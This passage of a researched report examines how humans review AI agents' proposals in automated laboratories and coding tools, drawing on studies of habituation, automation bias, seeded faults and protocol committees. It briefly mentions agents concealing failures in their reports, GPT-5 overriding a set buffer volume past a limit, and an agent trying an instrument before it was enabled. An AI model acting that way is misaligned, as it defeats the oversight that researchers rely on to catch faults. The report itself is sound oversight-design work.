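Other alerts have also had side effects. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing. But surgical infections increased at one hospital after it introduced an alert meant to shorten preventive antibiotic use in heart surgery.

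Hard stops work best in a laboratory for combinations that are almost never acceptable, such as sodium azide with acid, which releases a toxic and explosive gas. Software can apply such a rule to 720 proposals a day as reliably as to 72, but the number of exceptions grows with the volume. If the rules stop 1% of proposals, someone has to handle about seven exceptions a day instead of fewer than one, and a chemist with a good reason for the experiment has to wait. Rules that stop 10% would create 72 exceptions a day, as many as the reviewer could properly read. A hard stop also can't catch a fault that nobody has written a rule for.

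### Warnings that change or demand an action

People should habituate more slowly to a warning if its appearance varies. Campus Technology's *Slight Changes to Appearance of Privacy Warnings Significantly Improves Attention* (2018) describes a field experiment in which Anthony Vance and colleagues tested this. For three weeks, 102 students downloaded phone apps every weekday. Before each download, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as deleting their photos.

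At the start, students rejected 87% of the risky apps. By the end, those who always saw the same design rejected 55%, and those whose warnings kept changing colour, layout or animation rejected 76%. The students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, so people can evidently become habituated to far fewer warnings than the number of proposals a coding agent or a self-driving laboratory makes. They did better again after a day or more without warnings, which gives some support for rotating reviewers.

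The changing design slowed the decline without stopping it. In the researchers' statistical model, each further warning lowered the odds of a correct rejection by about 2.7% with the fixed design and 1.2% with the changing one. Students could see a little over twice as many changing warnings before their performance slipped by the same amount. This is a worthwhile gain for an easy change, but it falls well short of what a tenfold increase requires. Reviewers will also lose patience if they must find the "refuse" button in a new place each time. Vance says the trick is to vary the warnings until "people pay attention without being annoyed".

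Another approach is to make people do something with the important information before they can accept. For *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) designed windows that briefly blocked the riskier option. Some revealed the key text gradually, while others made the user drag the mouse across it or type it out. The safer option was always available immediately. In one experiment, people who thought they were reviewing online games saw a request to install software from "Miicr0s0ft". The better designs cut the share who chose the riskier option by up to half.

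A later experiment tested habituation by showing participants the same window many times with nothing useful in the highlighted field, then putting information they needed there. Participants whose window had made them wait or act were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision as the control group. This effect is large, but it was measured at the first change after one session of repetition. Over months, retyping might become as automatic as clicking.

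A laboratory could make reviewers type the highest temperature, or the name of the most hazardous reagent, before approving. At ten seconds per proposal, this would add 12 minutes to a day of 72 proposals and two hours to a day of 720. Whoever designs the check would also have to know in advance which field matters, because a reviewer who has just typed the right temperature may be no more likely to notice the wrong solvent.

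### Deciding before seeing the machine's advice

The designs above do little about automation bias. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested a remedy they call cognitive forcing. Their 199 participants chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. One design required people to make their own choice before seeing the AI's, another made them wait for its advice, and a third made them ask for it. As a group, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with showing the advice and an explanation. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped the most.

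Later results are mixed. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists cognitive forcing among the methods that helped people rely on AI appropriately in experiments. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations. The failure was clearest among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. A laboratory can't assume that all its reviewers enjoy such thinking, especially at the end of a long queue.

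Most of this research also concerns separate decisions with a right and a wrong answer. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that researchers have tested these methods less with interactive tools, where people want to work without interruption. Scientists' use of AI agents is much closer to this interactive work than to a series of separate decisions.

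In a laboratory, the reviewer could read the aim of an experiment and write down a sensible range of concentrations before seeing the software's choice. This might help with the problem in Anthropic's trial of data analysts, who mostly chose whichever reasonable option the agent favoured. But at two minutes per proposal, doing this for 720 proposals would take 24 hours. A laboratory with that many proposals could ask for written ranges only on a small random sample, or on the few choices that many later experiments depend on.

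Explanations are easier to provide but don't always help. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. Checking a long paragraph on why the software proposed a certain buffer probably takes at least as much effort as choosing the buffer alone. If a line gives the final volume next to the well's capacity, checking that the volume fits takes less effort than calculating it. That line takes no longer to read when there are ten times as many proposals, although someone still has to read it.

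### Seeded faults as practice

Airports have used seeded faults for years in a method called threat image projection. The X-ray machine inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. A message then tells the screener that the threat was fictional if they reported it, or that they missed it. The airport gets a record of hits and misses. The screener gets practice with objects that rarely appear and a reason to expect one in the next bag.

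Feedback of this kind may also help people miss fewer rare targets. In 2007, Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues tried several ways to get people to search for rare targets as carefully as for common ones. Most failed, but interrupting the ordinary task with short bursts of retraining worked. During these bursts, targets were common and people learned after every answer whether they were right. They then kept a more suitable threshold for reporting a target when targets were rare and they got no feedback.

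The bursts changed people's threshold but not their ability to see, so they also lead to more false alarms. Suppose the reviewer in the earlier bell-curve example now has 720 proposals a day, seven of them faulty. Lowering the threshold from 2 to 1 would catch two or three more faults a day, but the reviewer would also refuse nearly a hundred more sound experiments. That could be worthwhile if the faults would cause explosions, but not if they are only slightly wasteful duplicates.

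A five-minute burst in every hour takes the same share of a reviewer's day however long the queue is, but doesn't shorten the queue. Seeding faults among real proposals to make faults seem common takes more work as the number of proposals grows. If 1% of proposals are faulty and the laboratory wants reviewers to see a fault in 5% of the proposals they review, it has to add three faults to 72 proposals, or 30 to 720. Someone has to invent each of these faults and make sure the robot doesn't run it, even if a reviewer approves it.

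### Seeded faults as measurement

For measurement, the number of seeded faults doesn't need to grow with the number of proposals. Suppose a laboratory seeds 20 faults over a month and a reviewer catches 12. The estimated detection rate is 12/20, or 60%. A standard formula for a 95% interval, the Wilson interval, is

[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of seeded faults and *z* is 1.96. With *p* = 0.6 and *n* = 20, it runs from 39% to 78%.

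So the laboratory knows that this reviewer misses some obvious things, but can't tell whether the reviewer stops most faults or fewer than half. About 92 seeded faults would narrow the interval to roughly ten percentage points either side of the estimate. Both calculations assume that the faults are independent, that the reviewer is equally likely to catch each one, and that reviewers can't recognise the seeded proposals, for example by a colleague's writing style.

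Even a perfectly precise figure would cover only the kinds of fault that somebody thought to seed. If a share *q* of real faults resembles the seeded ones, the true detection rate is

*q* × (rate for seeded kinds) + (1 − *q*) × (rate for other kinds).

Suppose the reviewer catches 60% of faults of the seeded kinds, and half of all real faults are of those kinds. The true catch rate could then be anything from 30%, if the reviewer misses all the other faults, to 80%, if they catch them all. The laboratory can't look up *q*, because that would require counting faults nobody has noticed.

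Repeated seeding can make this worse. Reviewers who get feedback on wrong volumes and missing reagents will learn to look for those faults, and their scores will rise even if they get no better at finding others. The laboratory can check for this by holding back some kinds of fault until late in the year and comparing how often reviewers detect the new kinds and the familiar ones. It can also ask chemists from another group to write the faults, and keep a list of real faults discovered only after approval. If most of the faults on that list are unlike any in the seeded set, the 60% is weak evidence of how well the reviewer does on real work.

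## Reviews of whole plans, protocols and large changes

People seem to object more readily when one decision covers more of the work. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval before starting work, but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. If users reject more plans because they read them more closely, a laboratory would have a reason to replace many of its small sign-offs with a longer review of the whole campaign.

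### Why plans draw more rejections

The gap could also arise without closer reading, because a plan contains more choices to object to. Suppose a plan contains 16 separate choices and a user has a 3% chance of objecting to each, the same as for a single request. The chance of at least one objection is then 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%.

A rejection may also mean only that the user wants another draft. If users eventually approved every plan, a 39% rejection rate would mean they sent plans back 64 times for every 100 they approved. Anthropic planted its dangerous command in a permission prompt, not in a plan, so nobody knows whether the same testers would have noticed a dangerous step in a plan. A direct test would put the same step in a plan for half the testers and in a prompt for the other half.

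Developers have a good reason to read plans closely, since a plan is easy to change before the work starts. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes developers who concentrated their supervision on the plan so that they would have less to do later. Some had the agent interview them about missing details. Others had several agents work on the plan and treated any disagreement as a sign of a gap. In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two more wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. But 13 of the 21 also worried about subtle bugs that pass review, and such bugs are no easier to see when the review happens at a milestone.

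### Weighing choices together

Economists and psychologists call the way people group their decisions choice bracketing. In *Choice Bracketing*, Read, Loewenstein and Rabin (1999) distinguish broad bracketing, in which a person weighs the consequences of many choices together, from narrow bracketing, in which the person makes each choice in isolation. They conclude that broad bracketing generally leads to better outcomes, but that people often don't do it even when they could.

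In a study published in 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 150 people to look at two decisions before choosing an option in each. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and the second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people chose the sure gain and the gamble on the loss, which together are worse than the two options they rejected.

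| Combination | Share who chose it | Result 25% of the time | Result 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure gain, risky loss | 73% | Gain $240 | Lose $760 |
| Risky gain, sure loss | 3% | Gain $250 | Lose $750 |

The second combination is $10 better whatever happens. When Tversky and Kahneman showed another 86 people the two combinations already added up, all of them chose the second.

The first group saw both decisions together and still treated them separately. In more recent experiments, reported in *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, Andrew Ellis and David Freeman found that this behavior, called narrow bracketing, best described about three-quarters of their participants. So a laboratory can't assume that a reviewer who sees 96 wells on one screen will judge the plate as a whole. The reviewer may judge each well separately unless the screen also shows the totals.

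Totals matter most for risks that build up. A reviewer might reasonably accept a 1-in-5,000 chance of fire in a single experiment. Over a campaign of 1,920 such experiments, the chance of at least one fire is about 32%, which hardly anyone would accept.

Seeing options together can also change what people notice about each one. In a 1996 paper, the psychologist Christopher Hsee asked people to imagine they were music students looking for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. On average, people who saw only one dictionary offered $24 for the intact one or $20 for the torn one, while people who saw both offered $19 for the intact one and $27 for the torn one.

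Hsee's explanation is that few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad. Comparing the dictionaries made the number of entries meaningful. Similarly, a reviewer who sees one experiment with three replicates may have no idea whether three is too few. If similar experiments on the plate have eight, the reviewer will at least ask why.

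### Where comparison misleads

Comparing options is much less helpful for catching a fault they all share. If the software offers four campaign plans and all four rely on an assay too insensitive to detect the product, the reviewer could spend an hour choosing the best one and never consider rejecting them all.

Comparing plans side by side can also exaggerate small differences. Hsee and Jiao Zhang argued in 2004 that people who compare options this way overestimate how much the differences will matter to them later, when they have only the one they picked. A plan to test 12,000 compounds looks better than a plan to test 10,000, but the extra 2,000 may add almost nothing if they closely resemble the rest.

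A broader view also makes people more willing to accept individual losses. The economist Paul Samuelson wrote in 1963 about a colleague who refused an even bet to win $200 or lose $100 but would have accepted 100 such bets. The average gain is $50 a bet, and the chance of losing money over all 100 is about 1 in 2,300. That reasoning suits a campaign in which the worst result of an experiment is a wasted well, since good results make up for bad ones, but no number of successful wells makes up for an injury. Read and colleagues accept that narrower bracketing sometimes leads to better decisions, and an experiment with a serious hazard seems likely to be one of those cases.

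### Committees that approve protocols

Animal-care committees and research ethics committees already approve scientific studies as whole plans rather than one procedure at a time. They review a protocol that sets out a study's aim, procedures and safeguards, and researchers can then carry out the approved procedures without a signature for each one. These committees are the closest precedent for campaign review with a long record, although they mainly protect animals and patients and so look for different faults than a campaign reviewer would.

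Reviews of whole protocols have a poor record on consistency. Plous and Herzog (2001), in *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research*, randomly sampled 50 American animal-care committees. Each supplied three animal-behaviour protocols it had recently reviewed, and another committee in the sample reviewed them again. The first and second committees' approval decisions were statistically unrelated. Committees judged 61% of the 150 protocols to be hard to understand, poorly designed or unconvincing about the type and number of animals.

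The lack of a relationship is weak evidence against the committees. They had approved 98% of their own protocols, according to *Analysis of Animal Research Ethics Committee Membership at American Institutions* (Hansen, Goodman and Chandna, 2012). That leaves about three refusals in 150, too few to show whether second committees tended to refuse the same ones. The second committees were also much harsher, which is more revealing. Hansen and colleagues, whose team included staff of the animal-rights group PETA, suspect that committees favour their own institutions. On the 21 committees they examined, animal researchers made up two-thirds of the members on average. The difference in harshness could also arise because a home committee can question the applicant and may know the facility well, whereas an outside committee has only the document and loses nothing by refusing a study that has already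 been approved elsewhere.

Disagreement between committees sets a minimum error rate. If a protocol has one right verdict and two committees reach opposite verdicts, at least one of them is wrong. Two committees that split on 40% of protocols must therefore be wrong at least 20% of the time on average. Agreement doesn't show that committees are accurate, because two committees that approve everything always agree.

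Varga (2013), in *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process*, notes that the committees in the Plous and Herzog study disagreed significantly on every aspect of the protocols except expected pain, the one aspect for which they had detailed criteria. In an earlier study, Rebecca Dresser gave four invented protocols to 32 committees. The committees generally agreed on the need to reduce pain and distress but agreed less on how to judge whether the use of animals was justified. A laboratory that asks reviewers whether a campaign is "sound" should probably expect similar disagreement. It would do better to ask whether each condition has enough replicates to detect the smallest effect that matters.

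Committees that review research on people disagree too. *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial* describes an identical application sent to 12 British committees, whose members didn't know that others had it. Nine eventually approved the trial, and three refused because it would have enrolled babies unless their parents opted out. The split looks more like a disagreement about values than a lapse of attention, and a longer meeting might not have resolved it. Campaign reviewers will similarly disagree about how much risk or expense a result is worth.

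Reviewers can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. England's Health Research Authority regularly gives several of its committees the same project to review. Trace and Kolstoe (2017), in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, propose scoring such exercises by dividing the number of main themes by the total number of themes the committees raise. A low score means many of the concerns fall outside the main themes. It would be a warning sign in a laboratory too, since it would suggest that the faults found in a campaign depend heavily on who reviews it.

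Committee members' own accounts are not enough to show how thorough their reviews are. Milford, De Clercq and colleagues (2025), in *How animal ethics committees make decisions*, reviewed 12 studies. In one, members said they searched thoroughly for alternatives to using animals, but studies of application forms, decisions and meeting transcripts found only sporadic discussion of alternatives. Only one of the 12 studies looked at how committees assess research design, and it found that American committees rarely do so, partly because it is unclear whether they should. A review of a whole plan ought to catch a flawed design, but reviewers may not look for one unless somebody assigns them that job.

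### Hours spent and changes requested

Reviewers spend far more time on protocols than on permission prompts. *The activity of French Research Ethics Committees* estimates that a new protocol takes six hours of expert time and 4.5 hours of administration, not counting the committee meeting. Experts spend four of their six hours assessing the protocol and writing a report. If a laboratory spent six hours reviewing a campaign of 1,920 experiments, it would have about 11 seconds per experiment, so the reviewer would have to judge the design and leave most of the individual experiments unread.

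Reviewing larger units doesn't necessarily keep the workload manageable, either. Seoul National University's animal-care committee reviews about 1,000 protocols a year with 24 reviewers, according to *Improvement plans on the operation of the Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee*. At six hours per protocol, each reviewer would spend 250 hours a year, or about six working weeks, even if only one person read each protocol. Twelve South African committees reviewed an average of 12 protocols per meeting, with a range of four to 30, according to *Health Research Ethics Committees in South Africa 12 years into democracy*. Reviewers facing 30 protocols in one meeting may be in much the same position as someone facing a queue of prompts.

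Committees rarely refuse a protocol outright but often ask for changes. The six South African committees with figures for 2002 rejected an average of 4.5% of protocols. Azilagbetor, Shaw and Elger (2024), in *Animal Research Regulation*, cite data in which several European countries, including Britain, France and Germany, rejected no animal research applications. They suggest that researchers may know the requirements and design their projects to meet them. *Can an ethics officer role reduce delays in research ethics approval?* reports that 24 ethics committees in Britain gave an immediately favourable opinion to only 26% to 33% of applications in 2012 and 2013. An initial request for revision is therefore normal for whole protocols, and many plan rejections in Claude Code may also be requests for revision.

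The revisions that reviewers request do not always fix anything. *The institutional review board is an impediment to human research* (Rice, 2011), an opinion article, describes a trial of a Parkinson's disease treatment that went to review boards at many hospitals. Of the boards' changes to the consent form, 76% only added an institution's standard wording, and the boards made no substantive changes to the protocol. The process cost more than $100,000. By contrast, from 1989 to 2000, Swedish committees approved 18.1% of animal research applications only after changes, and most of the changes they requested would have reduced harm to the animals. Some of those applications were renewals of projects that a committee had already approved, so a second review was worthwhile, either because the first had missed something or because standards had risen since.

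### What happens after approval

A protocol review protects animals or patients only if researchers then follow the protocol, and there is little evidence on how often they do. Only one of the 19 studies that Varga reviewed examined compliance, and it used interviews and a questionnaire at a single facility.

The rules also require checks after the first approval. American committees must approve significant changes to a protocol and inspect their facilities at least every six months. In the European Union, researchers classify the expected severity of each procedure beforehand and later report how severe it was for each animal, so a committee can compare the forecast with the result. A laboratory could similarly ask its campaign reviewer to predict the number of failed wells, the amount of each hazardous reagent and the highest temperature, then check those predictions after the first round.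 Large errors would suggest that the reviewer had approved the plan without understanding it, or that the machines had not followed it.

### Large changes to software

Software engineers have better evidence on how review size affects fault detection, and much of it favours small reviews. In a 2019 experiment, Tobias Baum, Kurt Schneider and Alberto Bacchelli asked 50 people, mostly professional developers, to review one small and two larger code changes with seeded defects. They reviewed the small change significantly more effectively. Participants with greater working memory tended to find more of the defects that required connecting distant parts of the code, but working memory made almost no difference to other defects. This is a problem for campaign review, because the faults it should catch best are those that require a reviewer to keep many parts in mind.

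In a 2015 paper, Amiangshu Bosu, Michaela Greiler and Christian Bird studied 1.5 million review comments from five Microsoft projects. They found that the more files a change contained, the smaller the share of comments that were useful to its author. This is a correlation, and large changes may differ from small ones in other ways, such as urgency.

Splitting a large change doesn't necessarily help reviewers find more defects, however. In another 2019 experiment, Marco di Biase and colleagues gave 28 professional developers and graduate students a change to review, either whole or divided into coherent parts. Those who got the parts reported fewer false positives but found no more defects. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

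The results of the two experiments are consistent if detection depends mainly on how much there is to read, because Baum's larger changes contained more code than the small one, while di Biase's participants had the same code to read either way. In that case, a laboratory won't gain much by dividing a 40-page campaign plan into ten sign-offs, or lose much by combining ten sign-offs into one, provided reviewers read the same pages at the same pace.

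Review pace seems to matter. Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk analysed records from developers in a training programme and reported in 2009 that reviewing 200 lines an hour or fewer was effective, with developers finding nearly two-thirds of the defects in designs and more than half of those in code. They were checking their own work, which they already understood, so someone reviewing a machine's plan might do worse. At 200 lines an hour, a 2,000-line change would take ten hours to review. Few reviewers would spend that long on a single approval, and this may be the most common reason large reviews fail.

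### Treating the plan as the work

Even a perfect review of a plan can't show whether the machine will follow it. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. They cite five who treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what the agent did and judged its output partly by the quality of the plan. One of the five reads the plan, objects to anything that looks wrong and ignores the rest, saying, "I don't care what it does in between."

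Other remarks in the same interviews show why this is risky. One developer said that agents sometimes go off on a tangent instead of following instructions. Another, one of the five, had seen an agent make an important technical decision, then forget it hours later and make a different one. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, a developer called agents "great at executing, but pretty bad at preserving product direction over time". For this reason, some developers in that study kept the plan in front of the agent throughout the work.

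Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks. The agents of 2025 are also long out of date, and newer ones may keep to a plan better. But people now give agents much longer tasks, which leave more chances to depart from the plan.

A plan in an unfamiliar field is also hard to judge. One of the 17 had shipped a feature in a programming language that was new to them a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit". *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a woman with no formal training in software engineering used an agent to build a healthcare platform. She could not have built it alone, and reviewing all of its code was not realistic. A biologist who approves a campaign full of unfamiliar chemistry would be in a similar position, however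 many hours the laboratory set aside for review.

The developers who valued plans agreed on the overall design with the agent, then divided the work into small pieces that they could test separately. Some complained that after every correction they had to review all the code again, because the agent might have changed something else. A reviewer who sends back a campaign plan for one correction has the same problem unless the software marks every difference between the drafts.

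### When a larger unit improves review

Reviewing work in larger units is most justified when the parts address the same question. A reviewer can compare 12 catalysts tested on one plate under the same conditions, and the background needed to understand one well also explains the others. If a scientist puts eight unrelated assays on a plate to reduce the number of signatures, the reviewer still has to understand eight experiments and gains little from seeing them together.

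The reviewer then needs written criteria, a summary of totals, and enough time to read the larger document at the pace of a careful review of a small one. Software has to check any wells the reviewer has no time to read, and experiments that could seriously hurt someone should still need separate sign-off.

Someone also has to compare the work with the plan while the campaign is running, because limits on reagents and temperature won't catch every departure. If the software falls behind schedule and drops from four replicates to two, every well stays within the limits, but the results may no longer be enough to answer the campaign's question. The comparison should use the machines' own logs, since Mitchell and colleagues warn that agents sometimes give reports that conceal failures.

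Seeding faults in whole plans is harder than seeding them in wells, because each plan takes so long to review. A laboratory could instead have two people review the same plan independently and count how many faults they both find. If the first finds *a* faults, the second finds *b*, and *c* are the same, the estimated total is

*ab* / *c*.

If the first reviewer finds ten faults and the second finds eight, with four in common, the estimated total is 20. Together they have found 14, so about six remain. The formula assumes that every fault is equally easy to find and that what one reviewer finds doesn't depend on what the other finds. Some faults will be hard for both reviewers to find, so the true number remaining is probably higher than six.

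## Approval in AI-run laboratory campaigns

In two laboratory campaigns reported in 2026, people set the aim and the limits, and an AI system chose the individual experiments. One campaign tested tens of thousands of mixtures, so approving each would have taken a person months. The other tested only 28 wells, and a researcher could easily have approved each measurement but chose not to.

### GPT-5's protein campaign

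Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins in a mixture of cell extract, DNA and other ingredients, without living cells. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes six rounds of experiments to make one fluorescent protein more cheaply. OpenAI's GPT-5 designed the mixtures, and robots at Ginkgo Bioworks made and tested them. The cost fell to $422 per gram, compared with $698 in the best earlier report.

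By the paper's main count, GPT-5 designed 480 plates with 29,527 unique mixtures. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), gives 580 plates and more than 36,000 mixtures, as does the paper's discussion section. The paper's figures for the separate rounds add up to 28,008 mixtures. The conclusions below use the main count, and none of these differences would change them.

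Before a plate could run, software checked its layout, controls, number of replicates, reagents and volumes. GPT-5 produced twice as many designs as the team needed because some failed this check. People mainly prepared materials and loaded and unloaded the robots. Ginkgo's staff had written the robots' procedures, so GPT-5 could choose what went into each well but not how the robots handled it. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) quotes Ginkgo's co-founder Reshma Shetty as saying that people set the objective and "experimental guardrails" at the start.

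### What sign-off would have cost

Smith and colleagues don't describe anyone approving individual mixtures or plates. The table shows estimates of how long that would have taken, based on assumed times for each review.

| Approval unit | Sign-offs | Time for each | Total time | Average time per mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 29,527 | 1 minute | 492 hours | 60 seconds |
| Plate | 480 | 30 minutes | 240 hours | 29 seconds |
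| Round | 6 | 16 hours | 96 hours | 12 seconds |

At 40 hours a week, approving every mixture would take more than 12 weeks, approving every plate six weeks, and approving every round 12 working days. One person could have approved each of the 15,264 mixtures tested in the last three rounds, which took two months, by doing little else. But the best mixtures had up to about 20 ingredients. At one minute per mixture, that leaves roughly three seconds per ingredient for the largest.

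Allowing 16 hours to review each round would also give the reviewer under seven minutes per plate in the first round, which had 146 plates, and 30 minutes per plate in the second, which had 32. The reviewer would either need more time for the first round or have to read only a sample of it.

Review would also have slowed the campaign. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports that GPT-5 took about an hour to analyse a set of results and propose the next experiments. A two-day review takes far longer, but six would add less than three weeks to the six-month campaign.

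After the plates had run, the team found fundamental design flaws in two of them, or 0.4% of the total. A reviewer who spent 30 minutes on every plate and caught both flawed ones would have worked 120 hours for each one caught. That looks like a poor use of a scientist's time, unless the campaign had many other faults that nobody noticed.

### What a person could have seen

Both flawed plates had passed the software check. On one, GPT-5 had overridden the fixed volume of a buffer to make room for other reagents, which pushed the total above the 20 microlitres allowed. On the other, a unit conversion error left only glucose and ribose in each well, and the wells produced no protein.

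A biochemist could have spotted the second fault by reading any one mixture from that plate. A list of the plate's ingredients would also have shown it, but a summary of the whole round might have hidden it. Software could catch both faults once somebody had written the rules, and the team did add one after the volume error. Human reviewers are more useful for faults that nobody has thought of yet.

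People who notice a fault don't always refuse the proposal, though. Scientific American reports that GPT-5 once included so many reagents that it set the amount of water below zero. Technicians saw the problem and ran the experiments anyway, at a slightly larger volume. This sounds like the first flawed plate, although Smith and colleagues say the team discovered both flaws after the plates had run. If the magazine is right, going ahead may still have been sensible, since the data could still be useful. But a laboratory that relies on its technicians to catch faults should tell them when they may stop a plate.

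A reviewer reading each mixture might not have been able to tell which ones would work well. In the first three rounds, another language model acted as principal investigator and scored GPT-5's designs. The best mixtures came from both high- and low-scoring designs, and costs also fell in two rounds without scoring. Smith and colleagues couldn't establish whether the scores helped. A human expert might have judged the designs better, but a reviewer with a minute per mixture should probably look for mistakes rather than try to predict which mixtures will work.

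Other problems were visible only when comparing plates. Most plates incubated for 20 hours, but some were left for up to 30 when the laboratory was busy, and others had only six hours with shaking, so the same mixture could give different results on different plates. GPT-5 began receiving the actual incubation times in the fourth round. A reviewer of the first round's data could have asked for them much earlier.

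A reviewer might also have objected to how many things changed at once. Before the fourth round, the team switched to a different DNA template and improved the cell extract. In that round it also gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis tools and the paper describing the earlier cost record. Performance jumped, but nobody can say how much each change contributed. Although this doesn't matter for making cheap protein, the reviewer should have asked the team to make the changes separately if the aim was to find out what GPT-5 can do.

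A reviewer of the whole campaign could have asked at the start which containers and proteins mattered, questions the software check could not address. GPT-5's mixtures mostly ran in 384-well plates, but the headline cost came from small tubes, where reactions get more oxygen. Two of the best mixtures each made 3.04 grams of protein per litre in tubes, compared with 0.29 and 0.72 grams per litre in plates. The team also tried one mixture on 12 other proteins, and only six were produced in large enough amounts to see on a standard gel.

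### Where people stepped in

People did make important decisions between and during rounds. In the first round, replicates of the same mixture varied by more than 40%, a problem flagged in GPT-5's notes. The team diluted some stock solutions so the robots could dispense them more accurately, and changed others that were forming solids. Typical variation fell to 17%. The problem appeared only in the results, so nobody could have found it by reading the designs.

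After the second round, GPT-5 suggested so many new reagents that the team asked it to rank them. The team bought those that were commercially available and added them to the list for later rounds. By buying a reagent, the team in effect approved its use in thousands of possible mixtures. A decision about one reagent is also small enough for a person to think through properly, including the reagent's hazards, storage and disposal.

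### The Toronto oxidant screen

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes a University of Toronto campaign to find the best way to make an organic dye, with an AI agent controlling the measurements. The campaign compared six oxidant systems at four strengths each, with four control wells. The agent proposed this design, chemists reviewed it, and people prepared the plate by hand. The agent then chose which wells to measure and interpreted the results.

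A researcher approved the campaign once. The approval covered the objective, the metric for comparing wells, the measurement method, the injection volume, the maximum number of injections and the allowed wells. The researcher also had to turn on a separate switch before the agent could use the instrument. After that, software checked each request against the approved limits.

The agent made 465 tool calls, and the software refused or deferred 12 of its requests. One was an attempt to use the instrument before the researcher had turned on the switch. The others included repeated requests, requests for wells already in the queue, and attempts to use the instrument while it was busy. These checks prevented wasted measurements and collisions between users. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the checks didn't assess chemical hazards, so they couldn't have stopped a dangerous reaction.

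The longest stretch without a message from the researcher lasted 8 hours and 27 minutes. During that time the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. If each submission had needed approval, someone would have had to answer a request about every 39 minutes, or the instrument would have stood idle.

A person approving each measurement would have had little to check beyond whether the chosen well was the best one to measure next. The wells already contained their final mixtures, and the software tracked which ones the agent could measure. A poor choice would have wasted a few minutes of instrument time and a tiny amount of sample, so dropping individual sign-offs was reasonable here.

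Each condition in the screen had only one well, so the researchers couldn't separate a real effect from an error in preparing that well. For potassium permanganate, the best oxidant, the agent's readings at the four strengths were 30, 78, 27 and 100, on a scale where the best well scored 100. The drop at the third strength might be real chemistry or a pipetting mistake, and measuring the same well again wouldn't show which. The choice of oxidant looks safe, since no other system scored above about 8, but a reviewer who cared about the right amount of permanganate should have asked for duplicate wells. The plate had room for them, since the screen used only 28 of its 96 wells.

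### A limit that changed after approval

About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for measurements of every well and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went into the campaign record outside the approval process. The campaign used only 20 injections, because measurements made before approval didn't count towards the limit.

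This caused no harm, but it is a serious weakness. The software compares requests with the record, so if people can edit the record without approval, the software will enforce whatever number they enter. Here the researcher who wanted the change was entitled to make it, but a mistyped limit of 300 could have been entered the same way.

The request also changed the campaign's purpose. The original task was to find the best well with a limited number of measurements, so the agent had to choose which wells to skip. Once the researcher wanted every well measured, the agent could choose only the order and which wells to repeat. Liu and colleagues therefore had to test the agent's choices later, using a simulated instrument that returned the recorded data.

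In 23 simulated campaigns, the agent typically reached the best well at about its seventh injection. But when it had 28 injections, enough for the whole plate, it worked through the wells in order and reached the best one at its 21st. Only one run had a limit that high, so this may not be typical. If it is, raising the limit can change how the agent searches as well as how long.

The physical campaign provides no evidence about stopping either, because nobody used the stop controls. Liu and colleagues also haven't tested a case in which a bad result pauses the work until a person decides what to do.

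### How harmless experiments add up

Physical effects can build up over a campaign, as a small risk of fire does. Suppose a robot runs five rounds of four 96-well plates and empties every well into one waste bottle. Half the wells contain a little acid, and the other half a little sodium bicarbonate (baking soda). Mixing the waste from one well of each kind releases up to 12 millilitres of carbon dioxide. Someone has put a solid cap on the bottle instead of a vented one, and there are five litres of air above the liquid.

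| Work completed | Wells | Gas released | Rise in pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair of wells | 2 | 0.012 litres | 0.002 atmospheres |
| One plate | 96 | 0.58 litres | 0.12 atmospheres |
| One round | 384 | 2.3 litres | 0.46 atmospheres |
| Whole campaign | 1,920 | 11.5 litres | 2.3 atmospheres |

These figures ignore the gas that stays dissolved, but even allowing for it, the bottle could burst. A reviewer would refuse a single experiment that mixed 40 grams of baking soda with acid in a sealed bottle, but the campaign does the same thing in 1,920 small steps. Someone approving one well at a time would see nothing wrong, and someone approving one plate at a time would see the problem only if they knew what was already in the bottle.

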